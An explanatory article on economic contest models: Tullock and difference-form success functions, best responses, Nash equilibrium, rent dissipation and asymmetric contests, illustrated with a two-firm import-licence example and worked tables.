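# Contest models: how spending on a contested resource responds to what rivals spend

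## What is a contest, and how is wasteful spending measured?

A contest, in economics and game theory, is a competition in which all players spend irrecoverable resources to win a prize or a share of it. Suppose that two firms, A and B, lobby a ministry for a single import licence worth 100. A spends 30 on lawyers and trips to the capital, and B spends 20. If A gets the licence, it gains 70 and B loses 20; if B gets it, B gains 80 and A loses 30. Lawsuits, patent races, election campaigns and wars share this structure, and economists study them all with a small family of models, much of it descended from a paper that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. The models are used to work out how much each side will spend, how that changes when a rival spends more, and how much of the prize's value the spending uses up.

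Corchón's *The theory of contests* defines a contest by its players, the actions open to them, the prize, the cost of each action, and a rule that turns everybody's actions into chances of winning. In the licence example, the action is spending money. A player's outlay is the amount it spends, measured in the same units as the prize. The word "effort" is useful only where effort and its cost differ, as when two armies pay different prices for the same gun. The rule that turns actions into chances of winning is called the contest success function. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's *Economics of Conflict* (2007) likens it to a production function, which relates a factory's inputs to its output, except that in a contest each side's inputs work against the other's.

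If the rule gives A a 0.6 chance of the licence, A's expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30, and B's is 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. If the ministry instead divides an import quota worth 100, giving 60 to A and 40 to B, A again finishes with 30 and B with 20, but with certainty. A risk-neutral player, which cares only about its average gain, is indifferent between the two cases, which is why Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, could treat the success function as a probability or as a share. The two cases are not equivalent for players who dislike risk, as Hillman and Long note in *Rent Seeking* (2017), because such players prefer a certain 60 to a 0.6 chance of 100.

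### Four success functions

If a player spends x and its rival spends y, the player wins a lottery contest with probability x/(x + y), as though each unit of money bought one raffle ticket. A holds 30 of the 50 tickets, so its probability of winning is 0.6. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a research tournament that works almost literally this way. Firms pay for trials, each trial yields an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. A firm that ran 30 of the 50 trials has a 0.6 chance of having the best idea.

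In Tullock's general form, A's chance of winning is xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ), where x is A's outlay, y is the rival's, and the exponent r is the contest's decisiveness. If A spends 30 and the rival spends 20, A's chance is 0.6 at r = 1, 0.69 at r = 2 and 0.55 at r = 0.5. At r = 0, spending makes no difference. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the biggest spender is certain to win and everyone, including the losers, pays. A would then be certain to win with 30, but 21 would also be enough.

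In Hirshleifer's alternative, A's chance of winning depends on the gap between the outlays rather than their ratio. It equals 1/(1 + exp(k(y − x))), where k sets how much a given gap matters. With k = 0.04, A's lead of 10 gives A a chance of 0.60. This matches the lottery contest only by coincidence, and the match disappears when the outlays change.

| A's chance of winning | 30 against 20 | 60 against 40 | 130 against 120 | 0 against 30 |
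|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Tullock, r = 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0 |
| All-pay auction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference form, k = 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The last column mattered most to Hirshleifer. Under the ratio forms, a player that spends nothing against a rival that spends something gets nothing. Peace cannot last because, if both firms spend zero and have even chances, either can raise its chance from one half to certainty by spending even a small amount. Under the difference form, spending that amount raises its chance only slightly. With k = 0.04 and a prize of 100, the first unit a firm spends costs 1 and brings an expected gain of at most 1, so both firms can stay at zero and keep an expected 50 each. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited something like an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited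 conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors.

Corchón criticizes the difference form because its probabilities depend on the unit of account. If the outlays are restated in cents, A's lead of 10 becomes a lead of 1,000, which makes victory practically certain unless k is also rescaled.

### The axioms behind the ratio form

The choice of formula is somewhat arbitrary, and *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) tries to make it less so by deriving the formulas from axioms, general properties that one might want any contest to have. In Corchón's restatement, any positive outlay must give a player some chance of winning, and spending more must raise that player's chance and lower everyone else's. Identity must not matter, so players who swap outlays also swap chances. A contest among a few of the players must depend only on what those few spend. Finally, consistency requires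 that if one player stays away, the others keep their relative chances. For example, if three players have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the weakest withdraws, the other two have chances of 0.625 and 0.375.

These five properties lead to a formula in which an increasing function converts each outlay into an impact, and each player's chance of winning is its share of the total impact. To get Tullock's form, Skaperdas added homogeneity, the requirement that multiplying every outlay by the same number leaves the chances unchanged. The difference form follows if the requirement is instead that adding the same amount to every outlay leaves the chances unchanged.

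Homogeneity requires each firm's chance of winning to be the same whether outlays are counted in dollars or euros, which rules out head starts. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, gives an example with three contestants who spend 2, 1 and 0 and whose impact is 1 plus the outlay. The biggest spender has 3 of the 6 units of total impact, so its chance of winning is one half. If every outlay doubles, its chance rises to 5/9. Yu therefore applies the scaling requirement only to the part of a contestant's impact that comes from its spending, which allows an incumbent or a favoured applicant to start ahead. Yu also notes that the proof requires at least three contestants and that counterexamples exist for two. For the two-firm licence, then, the ratio form is a convenient assumption that Skaperdas's axioms do not establish.

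Corchón doubts the consistency axiom and uses a small sports league to show why. Three teams play each other twice, with three points for a win and one for a draw. Team 1 takes 4 points from its games with Team 2, which takes 1, and Team 2 beats Team 3 twice. The games between Teams 1 and 3 then decide the title. Half the time Team 3 wins both, the three teams finish with 4, 7 and 6 points, and Team 2 is champion. The other half Team 1 wins both, they finish with 10, 7 and 0, and Team 1 is champion. So Teams 1 and 2 have equal chances. If Team 3 never enters the league, consistency requires Teams 1 and 2 to keep equal chances, but Team 1 always finishes ahead on points. The objection has force where rivals meet in pairs, because removing a rival also removes the results of its matches. I see no comparable difficulty for a ministry that judges all its applications together.

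### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A success function gives each player's chance of winning for any set of outlays, but it doesn't determine what the players will spend. To work that out, economists start from the best response, the outlay that maximises a player's expected payoff given what the rivals spend. In the lottery contest for the licence, A's 30 was not a best response to B's 20. A could have raised its expected payoff from 30 to 30.6 by cutting its outlay to about 24.7, because the last few units cost more than the extra chance of winning was worth. B's best response to A's 30 was about 24.8, more than the 20 it spent.

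In a Nash equilibrium, each player's outlay is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Corchón traces the idea from Cournot in 1838 to John Nash in 1950. In the licence example, each firm spends 25 in equilibrium. If its rival spends 25, a firm has an expected net gain of 25 from spending 25, compared with 24.4 from spending 20 and 24.5 from spending 30. Each firm has an even chance of winning, and together they spend 50.

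### Rent dissipation

Those 50 units are half the value of the licence. Economists call this ratio of total spending to the value of the prize "rent dissipation". *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) uses expected total spending, since spending can be random. A rent here is a privileged benefit, such as a monopoly profit that open competition would have eliminated.

The idea grew out of a puzzle about monopoly. When a monopolist raises its price, some buyers give the product up, and their loss, which benefits no one, appears as a small triangle on the textbook diagram. The remaining buyers pay more, and their extra payments form a much larger rectangle. Economists used to leave the rectangle out of the social cost because the money only changed hands. Estimates of the triangle were tiny. Arnold Harberger's figure for the United States in 1929 was 0.07 percent of national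 product. Tullock began *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) by pointing out how odd it was that practices economists deplored had such small estimated costs.

Tullock argued that firms will spend money to win the monopoly profit represented by the rectangle. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that can secure a monopoly profit of $100 by investing $99 in driving out its competitors. The firm will invest, because it still gains $1. In theft, likewise, the stolen money is a transfer, but the thief's preparations and the victim's precautions use up real resources.

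Krueger named rent seeking in 1974, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, and described how the competition worked. Where governments allotted import licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had reason to build plants that would stand idle. Where licences were allotted in proportion to applications, too many small importers went into business. Where officials decided, applicants travelled to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. Krueger estimated that rents were 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone were about 15 percent of Turkey's national product in 1968. These are estimates of the prizes. Krueger had no count of what people spent to win them, and inferred that they spent heavily from the size of the rents and the ease of competing for them.

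Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a working paper that became a journal article the following year, set out the assumptions needed to infer waste from the size of the prize. Firms compete for monopolies until the expected profit is zero, and the cost of obtaining a monopoly does not rise as more firms try. If ten risk-neutral firms have equal chances of a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000, and together they spend the whole million. Losers spend most of that money, which Posner thought helped explain why so few people had noticed the cost. Posner calculated that if the triangle was 0.1 percent of national product, Harberger's other figures implied a rectangle of 3.3 percent, though Posner distrusted those figures. Nearly all of the resulting cost depends on the zero-profit assumption, under which firms spend the full rectangle. Higgins, Shughart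 and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, find the same exact dissipation, a dollar spent to capture a dollar, in Tullock's 1967 article, in Krueger and in Posner.

Tullock's 1980 paper made it possible to calculate dissipation by using a success function to work out what each player would spend, then adding up the amounts. For n identical players and r no greater than 1, Corchón's formula gives each an equilibrium outlay of r(n − 1)/n² times the prize. In a lottery contest, Posner's ten firms would therefore spend $90,000 each, or 90 percent of the prize in total, and two firms would spend 50 percent in total. Halving r halves these figures. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) restates the result in terms of costs: if the cost of effort rises with its square, dissipation never exceeds one half, however many rivals enter. Dissipation then approaches 100 percent only in a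 lottery contest with constant unit costs, as the number of players grows. For high values of r, Tullock also reported total spending above the value of the prize, but later theorists disputed this.

Direct measurement has not settled how much of a rent is dissipated. Hillman and Long observe that outsiders seldom see the spending, and that winners tend to attribute their success to their own competence. They add that Tullock came to doubt full dissipation because he saw far less lobbying than the value of the available rents would suggest.

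### Three benchmarks for overspending

A complaint that rivals spend "too much" is ambiguous without a benchmark. The table shows a lottery contest for a prize of 100 between two firms that spend equal amounts.

| Outlay of each firm | Total outlay | Expected payoff of each | What the total exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | Nothing |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | The firms' joint choice |
| 35 | 70 | 15 | The joint choice and the Nash prediction |
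| 60 | 120 | −10 | The joint choice, the Nash prediction and the prize |

If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would spend nothing and let the ministry toss a coin. Compared with that, even the equilibrium outlay of 25 is excessive, although neither firm is making a mistake. Overbidding means spending more than the Nash prediction. At 35 each, the firms overbid but still expect to profit. Overdissipation means that total spending exceeds the prize, which here leaves the firms worse off on average than if they had not competed.

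The joint benchmark counts only the players' own interests, so it measures social waste only when their spending is useless to everyone else. Research spending in a patent race, for example, may produce inventions. In Posner's airline example, airlines that could not compete on fares competed on service, which passengers valued, though at less than it cost. Krueger and Posner both argue that even bribes, which seem only to transfer money to officials, lead to waste because lucrative posts draw people to spend resources competing for them.

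The Nash benchmark depends on the number of players and on r. In a lottery contest for the licence, a total outlay of 70 is overbidding when two firms compete but is 20 below the prediction when ten do.

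## How does a player's best outlay depend on the rivals' total?

A player's best outlay rises with the rivals' total spending up to a point and then falls. In the two-firm contest for an import licence worth 100, a firm's best reply is 9 if its rival spends 1, 25 if the rival spends 25, and 9 again if the rival spends 81. In a lottery contest, the whole curve can be found with a short calculation.

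### The best-response formula

Suppose a player values the prize at V and spends x, while its rivals spend Y in total. The player's expected payoff is V·x/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of outlay costs 1 and raises the player's chance of winning by about Y/(x + Y)², the derivative of x/(x + Y). The extra unit is worth buying as long as V·Y/(x + Y)² is above 1. That quantity falls steadily as x grows, so the payoff has a single peak, where (x + Y)² = VY. Taking square roots gives x + Y = √(VY), and the best response is

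x = √(VY) − Y.

Once Y reaches V, even the first unit brings an expected gain of no more than its cost, and the best outlay is zero. For a prize of 100 the formula gives these values:

| Rivals' total (Y) | Best response | Response slope | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 | 0.90 | 81 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 64 |
| 6.25 | 18.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 56.25 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.50 | 25 |
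| 49 | 21 | −0.29 | 0.30 | 9 |
| 81 | 9 | −0.44 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.50, then 0 | 0 | 0 |

The response slope, ½√(V/Y) − 1, is the change in the best response when the rivals' total rises by one unit. It is above 1 when Y is below V/16, which is 6.25 here. In that range the response is excessive, meaning that the player adds more than the rivals do. For example, if the rivals go from 1 to 4, they add 3 and the player's best reply is to add 7. The threshold applies to small increases, because a large one can take Y past 6.25, where the slope is below 1. If the rivals go from 1 to 16, they add 15 and the player's best reply is also to add exactly 15.

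As the rivals' total, Y, rises from V/16 to V/4, the player's best response also rises, but by less than Y does. The player still outspends its rivals combined until Y reaches V/4, where its best response peaks at V/4. Beyond that point, the player spends less than its rivals combined, and its spending falls as theirs rises.

A player's best outlay never exceeds a quarter of the prize, whatever the rivals' total. A risk-neutral player that spends 35 for a prize of 100 is therefore spending too much, no matter what it expects its rivals to spend.

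If a player cuts its outlay when its rivals spend more, the cut is always smaller than the rivals' increase. Total outlay equals √(VY) as long as the player takes part, so it rises with Y. With V = 100, if rivals raise their outlay from 49 to 81, the player cuts its own from 21 to 9, and the total rises from 70 to 90.

The formula fails when the rivals' total, Y, is zero. Any positive outlay then wins for certain, but so would half that amount, so there is no best outlay. Ghosh (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, assumes that a player in this position makes some small fixed outlay.

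### Why the response rises and then falls

The lottery contest again works like a raffle with T tickets, of which rivals hold Y. If the player buys one more ticket, it is drawn with probability 1/(T + 1). Drawing it changes the result only if a rival would otherwise have won, which has probability Y/T. The player's chance of winning therefore rises by the product of these two probabilities.

When rivals spend more, Y/T rises because the player is more likely to lose with the tickets already held. But 1/(T + 1), the chance that one additional ticket is drawn, falls. If the player holds 20 tickets for a prize of 100 and a rival holds 1, another ticket adds only 0.22 to the player's expected winnings, because the player already has a 20 in 21 chance of winning. Against a rival with 25 tickets, it adds 1.21, which is more than it costs. Against a rival with 80, it adds 0.79, because the new ticket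 has only a 1 in 101 chance of being drawn.

For a given x, an extra unit of spending is most valuable to the player when Y equals x. An increase in the rivals' spending raises that value while Y is below x and lowers it once Y is above x. The curve therefore peaks where the player and its rivals spend the same amount.

Gama and Rietzke (2017) show in *Robust Comparative Statics in Contests* that this pattern does not depend on the raffle or on constant costs. They find that in any contest where a player's chance of winning is its share of the total impact, the best response rises with the rivals' total where the player's own impact exceeds its rivals' combined impact, and falls where it is smaller. The response may jump between the two regions.

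A contest can also end with nobody winning the prize, as when every firm in a patent race fails. This is like adding blank tickets to the raffle. A player's best outlay then rises with its rivals' spending only if it holds more tickets than the rivals and the blanks together. Under the lottery formula with a prize of 100 and 25 blanks, the best outlay is 25 when rivals spend nothing and falls as they spend more. Even 6.25 blanks rule out an excessive response. The steep part of the curve therefore appears only in contests that somebody is nearly sure to win.

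### Equilibrium among equal players

Suppose that n players value the prize equally and each spends x. Each then faces a rival total of (n − 1)x, and the condition x + Y = √(VY) becomes nx = √(V(n − 1)x). Squaring both sides and dividing by x gives Corchón's formula for the case r = 1:

x = (n − 1)V/n² for each player, and (n − 1)V/n in total.

Each player wins with probability 1/n and expects a payoff of V/n². Substituting the rivals' total into the slope formula gives a response slope of −(n − 2)/(2(n − 1)).

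| Players (V = 100) | Outlay of each | Rivals' total | Total outlay | Expected payoff | Response slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 11.1 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 56.25 | 75 | 6.25 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 9 | 81 | 90 | 1 | −0.44 |

In equilibrium, two equal players are both at the top of the curve, where the slope is zero. If one player overspends by 5, the other's best response falls only from 25 to 24.8, and if the first underspends by 5, the other's best response falls to 24.7. With three or more equal players, each player's rivals together outspend it, so every player is on the falling side of the curve. If one of ten players spends an extra unit, each of the others should cut its outlay by about 0.44.

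A symmetric equilibrium is never on the rising side, because the player's equal rivals together spend at least as much as the player. An excessive response therefore requires unequal players or a starting point well away from equilibrium. It also requires the rivals' total to be less than a sixteenth of the prize.

In the lottery contest, a more valuable prize leaves every player better off, since each player's expected payoff, V/n², rises with V. Gama and Rietzke show by example that when impact gets cheaper as a player produces more of it, a more valuable prize can lead rivals to spend so much more that everyone's expected payoff falls.

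### Aggregative games and share functions

To choose its best outlay in a lottery contest, a player needs to know only the total its rivals spend. Rivals that spend 10, 10 and 5 leave it with the same chance of winning, whatever it spends itself, as a single rival that spends 25. Economists call a game aggregative when each player's payoff depends only on its own action and the sum of everybody's actions.

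At other values of r, the player's best outlay depends on how the rivals' spending is divided among them as well as on its total. If r = 2 and the player spends 20, its chance of winning is 0.64 against the three small rivals and 0.39 against the single large one, because squaring gives one large outlay more weight than several small ones with the same total. Corchón restores the aggregative form by treating players as if they chose their impact, xʳ, directly, so that the relevant sum is total impact.

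Corchón points out that the usual general theorems about aggregative games require best responses that only rise or only fall. Jensen (2015) later used the aggregative structure to work out how equilibria shift in contests between unequal players without this requirement, in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*.

Finding the equilibrium is a separate difficulty. The standard method solves all n best responses at once, and Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, observe that most researchers avoided the resulting tangle by studying two players or identical ones. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, start instead from the grand total X, which includes the player's own outlay. They ask what outlay would be a best response to the rest of that total. In a lottery contest X = √(VY)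 and Y = X − x, so X² = V(X − x), and

x = X − X²/V.

Dividing the player's outlay by the total, X, gives the player's share, 1 − X/V, or zero if X is at least V. This share function falls in a straight line as X rises to V, whereas the outlay rises and then falls. If the prize is worth 100 and the total is 60, the player's share is 0.4, which is an outlay of 24. The rivals then spend 36, and the best response to 36 is 24.

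In equilibrium the shares add up to 1. Because every share falls as X rises, only one total can satisfy this condition, so the lottery contest has exactly one equilibrium. For n identical players the condition is n(1 − X/V) = 1, which again gives a total of (n − 1)V/n.

The method is most useful when players differ. Suppose two firms value a licence at 100 and a third values it at 40. The first two alone would spend 50 in total. The third firm's share falls to zero once the total reaches 40, so it stays out. If it valued the licence at 60, it would take part. The three shares would then add up to 1 at a total of about 54.5, and the third firm would spend about 5 of that. A larger number of high-value firms can also keep others out. Five firms that value the licence at 100 spend 80 between them, which excludes every firm that values it at 80 or less, no matter how many such firms there are.

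Cornes and Hartley let players differ in how much impact each unit of money buys, which changes the share lines in the same way. They prove that m active players together spend at most (m − 1)/m of the prize's value, and that they reach this limit only if they are identical, so inequality among the active players lowers spending.

Their earlier paper applies share functions to players who dislike risk to different degrees. They construct a sequence of ever larger contests in which total outlay approaches the full value of the prize, even though every player is risk averse.

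### How decisiveness changes the response

Pérez-Castrillo and Verdier (1992), in *A general analysis of rent-seeking games*, stress that the shape of the response curve determines what outcomes a contest can have, and that the shape depends on the technology of rent seeking. In Tullock's function that technology is the exponent r. The condition for a best response, multiplied through by x, becomes

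x = r·V·p(1 − p),

where p is the player's chance of winning at its chosen outlay. In the lottery contest, a player with a 0.9 chance spends 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9, as before. For any r, the expression is greatest when the contest is even, and the player then spends rV/4.

The expected payoff is Vp − rVp(1 − p), which is negative when p is below (r − 1)/r. It is never negative for r up to 1. At r = 1.5, a player should take part only if it can get at least a one-third chance of winning, and at r = 2, at least a one-half chance. The table gives the best response to a single rival for a prize of 100.

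| Rival's outlay | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.6 | 16 | 15.4 | 14.0 |
| 25 | 12.1 | 25 | 35.2 | 40.2 |
| 49 | 10.9 | 21 | 35.3 | 50.0 |
| 60 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 0.5, the player's best outlay barely changes with the rival's. At r = 1.5, it peaks at 37.5 when the rival spends about the same, falls to 33.3 as the rival's outlay rises to 52.9, and drops to zero if the rival spends any more. At r = 2, it rises to 50 and then drops to zero without a gradual decline.

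At r = 0.5, a player never gives up, partly because of the formula used. Below r = 1, the first bit of spending has an unlimited marginal effect, so some outlay is always worthwhile. Cornes and Hartley find this unlimited effect economically implausible and show that it alone keeps total outlay below half the prize at r = 0.5. If returns still diminish but the first unit has only a finite effect, total outlay again approaches the whole prize as the number of players grows.

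When r is above 2, two active players would each need a better than even chance of winning, which is impossible, so no pair of fixed outlays can be an equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley, extending Pérez-Castrillo and Verdier's results, prove that a contest among identical players has an equilibrium in fixed outlays only if r is at most 2.

When r is between 1 and 2, an equilibrium among identical players exists but may not be unique. For example, with three identical firms, r = 1.5 and a prize of 100, all three may compete, spending 33.3 each and using up the whole prize. Or any two may spend 37.5 each while the third stays out because it would lose money by entering. In the second case, the active and idle firms face the same total impact and all respond optimally, so the total alone no longer determines a player's share.

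This makes equilibria harder to find in large contests between unequal competitors, such as Bitcoin mining. If every contestant has an r of 1 or less, a computer can find the equilibrium quickly by trying totals until the shares add up to 1. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows that contestants with an r between 1 and 2 make the problem harder, because the computer must also work out which of them take part. If there are more than a few of these contestants relative to the size of the contest, deciding whether an equilibrium in fixed outlays exists is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

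### Suppression and empowerment

In all of these versions, when the leader (the player spending more) increases its spending, the player behind gains less from its next unit. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) calls this suppression and calls the reverse empowerment. If A spends 40 and B spends 20 in a lottery contest, B's next unit adds about 1.1 percentage points to its chance of winning. If A raises its spending to 80, B's next unit adds only 0.8 points.

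To test for suppression in general, they use the cross-derivative of A's chance of winning, which measures how B's outlay changes the effect of A's next unit. With x for A's outlay and y for B's, it is

r²xʳ⁻¹yʳ⁻¹(xʳ − yʳ)/(xʳ + yʳ)³.

Every factor here is positive except possibly xʳ − yʳ, so the sign depends only on who spends more. When A leads, B's spending makes A's next unit more effective. Because the two chances must sum to 1, A's spending makes B's next unit less effective by the same amount. No choice of r changes this. A researcher who adopts Tullock's formula has therefore assumed, before looking at any particular contest, that the outspent player spends less when the rival spends more. Hirshleifer's difference form is little help, because with the usual bell-shaped noise it is also suppressive between closely matched players, and no version of it is empowering everywhere.

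Sorokin and Matros describe settings in which one player's effort can make a rival's effort either less or more productive. Under strong patent protection, extra research by the leading firm closes off a line of work and makes the laggard's research less useful. Under weak protection, the leader's discoveries leak out and make the laggard's research more productive. Likewise, in cycling, the rider in front shields the one behind from the wind.

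To allow for both cases, they write A's chance of winning as

½ + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy),

where x and y are now efforts and each unit of effort costs θ. The constant c is the return to effort near zero, and b makes that return diminish. The cross-derivative is 2a(x − y), so the contest is suppressive if a is positive and empowering if a is negative. A cubic is the simplest polynomial that can do this, since in any simpler one that treats the players alike, one player's effort has no influence on the effect of the other's.

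Empowerment inverts the response curve, so an outspent player raises its effort instead of lowering it. Let the prize be 1, b = c = 1 and θ = 0.5. With a = 1, each player's equilibrium effort is 0.29, and if the rival raises its effort to 0.40, the best response falls slightly, to 0.28. With a = −2, equilibrium effort is 0.21, and a rival effort of 0.40 raises the best response to 0.23.

At a symmetric equilibrium, effort solves ax² − 2bx + c − θ = 0, which gives these results for the same numbers:

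| a | Average effort of each player | Total cost as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.21 | 21% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 25% |

Spending rises at first because stronger suppression makes a lead more valuable, and both players work harder to avoid falling behind. The largest a for which the equation has a solution is b²/(c − θ), which equals 2 here. Above that value, no effort level is a best response to itself, so the players must randomise.

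A player randomises only if it is indifferent between several efforts, which requires the rival's average effort multiplied by a to equal b, the strength of diminishing returns. Average effort is therefore b/a, which falls as a rises. Very strong suppression thus lowers average spending, but nobody can predict how much either side will spend on a given occasion.

The peak depends on the cubic form. The formula can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1, so Sorokin and Matros cut it off at those limits. They prove that the equilibria remain equilibria after this change over a range that includes the values in the table. When outlays are very unequal, a larger outlay can lower a player's chance of winning. Their examples show where empowerment might occur, but Sorokin and Matros do not measure the value of a in any real contest.

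The sign of a would also affect how much an organiser should tell players about their own costs. When players know their own costs but not their rivals', greater variation in costs lowers average effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment, as long as every player still takes part. An organiser who wants the most effort should therefore keep players uninformed about their own costs in a suppressive contest and inform them fully in an empowering one.

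## When one side is stronger, who escalates and who gives way?

In a two-player lottery contest, the favourite responds to a small increase in its rival's spending by spending more, and the underdog responds by spending less. The size of these responses depends on whether the players are unequal because one has more to gain from winning or because one gets more impact from each unit it spends. When the favourite has an 80 percent chance of winning, its response is four times as strong if its advantage comes from having more to gain than if it comes from more effective spending.

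### Equilibrium with unequal stakes

Suppose that firm A values the import licence at V₁ and firm B values it at V₂. A might be an incumbent that would keep a monopoly by winning, while B would have to share the market. If A spends x and B spends y, A's best-response condition is (x + y)² = V₁y and B's is (x + y)² = V₂x. In equilibrium both conditions hold, so V₁y = V₂x, and the firms' outlays are in the same proportion as their stakes. Solving for the outlays gives

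x = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)² and y = V₁V₂²/(V₁ + V₂)², with a total of V₁V₂/(V₁ + V₂).

A's chance of winning, p, is V₁/(V₁ + V₂), and each firm spends the fraction p(1 − p) of its own stake. If the licence is worth 400 to A and 100 to B, A spends 64, B spends 16, and A wins with probability 0.8. A's expected payoff is 256 and B's is 4.

Two equal players would both gain by tossing a coin instead of competing. Corchón shows that the favourite no longer gains from this when its stake is more than 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times the underdog's. In the example, a coin toss would be worth 200 to A and 50 to B, so B would accept one but A would refuse.

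### When the response is excessive

A's response slope is ½√(V₁/y) − 1. In equilibrium y equals V₁(1 − p)², so the slope depends only on A's chance of winning:

response slope = (2p − 1)/(2(1 − p)).

The same formula gives B's slope if p is B's chance.

| Ratio of stakes | Favourite's chance | Favourite's slope | Underdog's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
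| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.50 | −0.38 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 4.00 | −0.44 |

The slope of the favourite's response to the underdog's spending is positive and has no upper limit. The slope of the underdog's response is negative but never falls below −0.5. When the favourite's chance of winning exceeds 3/4, which requires a stake more than three times the underdog's, it responds to an increase in the underdog's spending with a larger increase of its own.

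Suppose A's stake is 400 and B's is 100. If B raises its outlay from 16 to 20, A's best reply is to raise its own from 64 to 69.4, an increase of 5.4. A's total increase stays larger than B's until B reaches 36, when both have added 20.

A large reply is worthwhile because A has so much to lose. Each extra unit that B spends lowers A's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which reduces A's expected winnings by about 4. Winning back part of that loss justifies spending more than B did. The response is larger than the provocation, but any other outlay would leave A worse off. This reply takes B's new outlay as given; how B reacts in turn is a separate question about repeated play.

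### Unequal effectiveness

Now suppose both firms value the licence at 100, but each unit of A's money counts for as much as four of B's, perhaps because A knows the officials. A's chance of winning is 4x/(4x + y). In equilibrium both firms spend 16, and A again wins with probability 0.8.

| | Unequal stakes | Unequal effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes of A and B | 400 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
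| Impact of one unit of outlay | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| A's chance of winning | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Outlays | 64 and 16 | 16 and 16 |
| A's response slope | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| B's response slope | −0.375 | −1.5 |
| Expected payoffs | 256 and 4 | 64 and 4 |

If B spends one more unit, A still wants to add 1.5 units of impact, but this now takes only 0.375 units of spending. If A spends one more unit, B faces four more units of impact and cuts its spending by 1.5 units. When both sides' spending is equally effective, an underdog always cuts by less than the favourite adds, but it can cut by more when the favourite's spending is more effective.

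Both advantages fit into one formula. If the stakes are V₁ and V₂, and p reflects both stakes and effectiveness, A's slope in equilibrium is

(V₁/V₂) × (1 − 1/(2p)).

The second factor is always below one half, so with equal stakes the favourite's slope never reaches 0.5, however great its advantage in effectiveness. An excessive response requires the favourite's stake to be more than twice the underdog's. Above that ratio, greater effectiveness can make the response excessive. With stakes of 250 for A and 100 for its rival, and equal effectiveness, A's slope is 0.75. If A's spending is also four times as effective, its chance of winning rises from 0.71 to 0.91 and its slope rises to 1.125.

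A cost advantage has the same effect as greater effectiveness when spending is measured in money. Suppose two armies each value a territory at 100, and a gun costs one army 0.25 and the other 1. The low-cost army buys 64 guns and the high-cost army buys 16, so each spends 16. If the high-cost army spends 1 on another gun, the low-cost army's best reply is to buy 1.5 more for 0.375. That response looks excessive when measured in guns but not in money.

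Corchón proves that two players with the same stakes and costs spend the same amount under any success function that depends only on the ratio of their outlays, however strongly it favors one of them, so the result is not limited to the lottery formula. In *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, March and Sahm (2016) tested such a contest in the laboratory and found that subjects spent less against a stronger opponent but not against a weaker one.

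With three players, spending is no longer equal. In one of Corchón's examples, the players would have chances of winning of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25 if they all spent the same. In equilibrium, their chances are 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. Corchón remarks that players with better initial chances spend less, but under his formula, with a prize of 100, the two stronger players spend 24.5 each and the weakest spends 12.2.

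More effective spending can also make up for having less at stake. If A values the licence at 400 and B at 100, but each unit B spends counts four times as much as one of A's, the contest is even. A then spends 100 and B spends 25, and both response slopes are zero. So one player can spend much more than the other without being the favourite.

A head start can also save a firm money without making it the favourite. *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) includes a lottery contest in which players hold some tickets before they spend anything. If both firms value the licence at 100 and A starts with 10 free tickets, A buys 15 and B buys 25, so each has 25 tickets and an even chance of winning. The same happens with any head start smaller than the 25 tickets A would otherwise have bought.

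### What happens when a stake changes

A response slope describes how one player's spending changes when the other's spending changes. A change in one player's stake moves both players to a new equilibrium, which depends on whose stake changed.

| Stakes of A and B | A's outlay | B's outlay | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 100 | 64 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 900 and 100 | 81 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 400 and 200 | 88.9 | 44.4 | 0.67 |
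| 400 and 50 | 39.5 | 4.9 | 0.89 |

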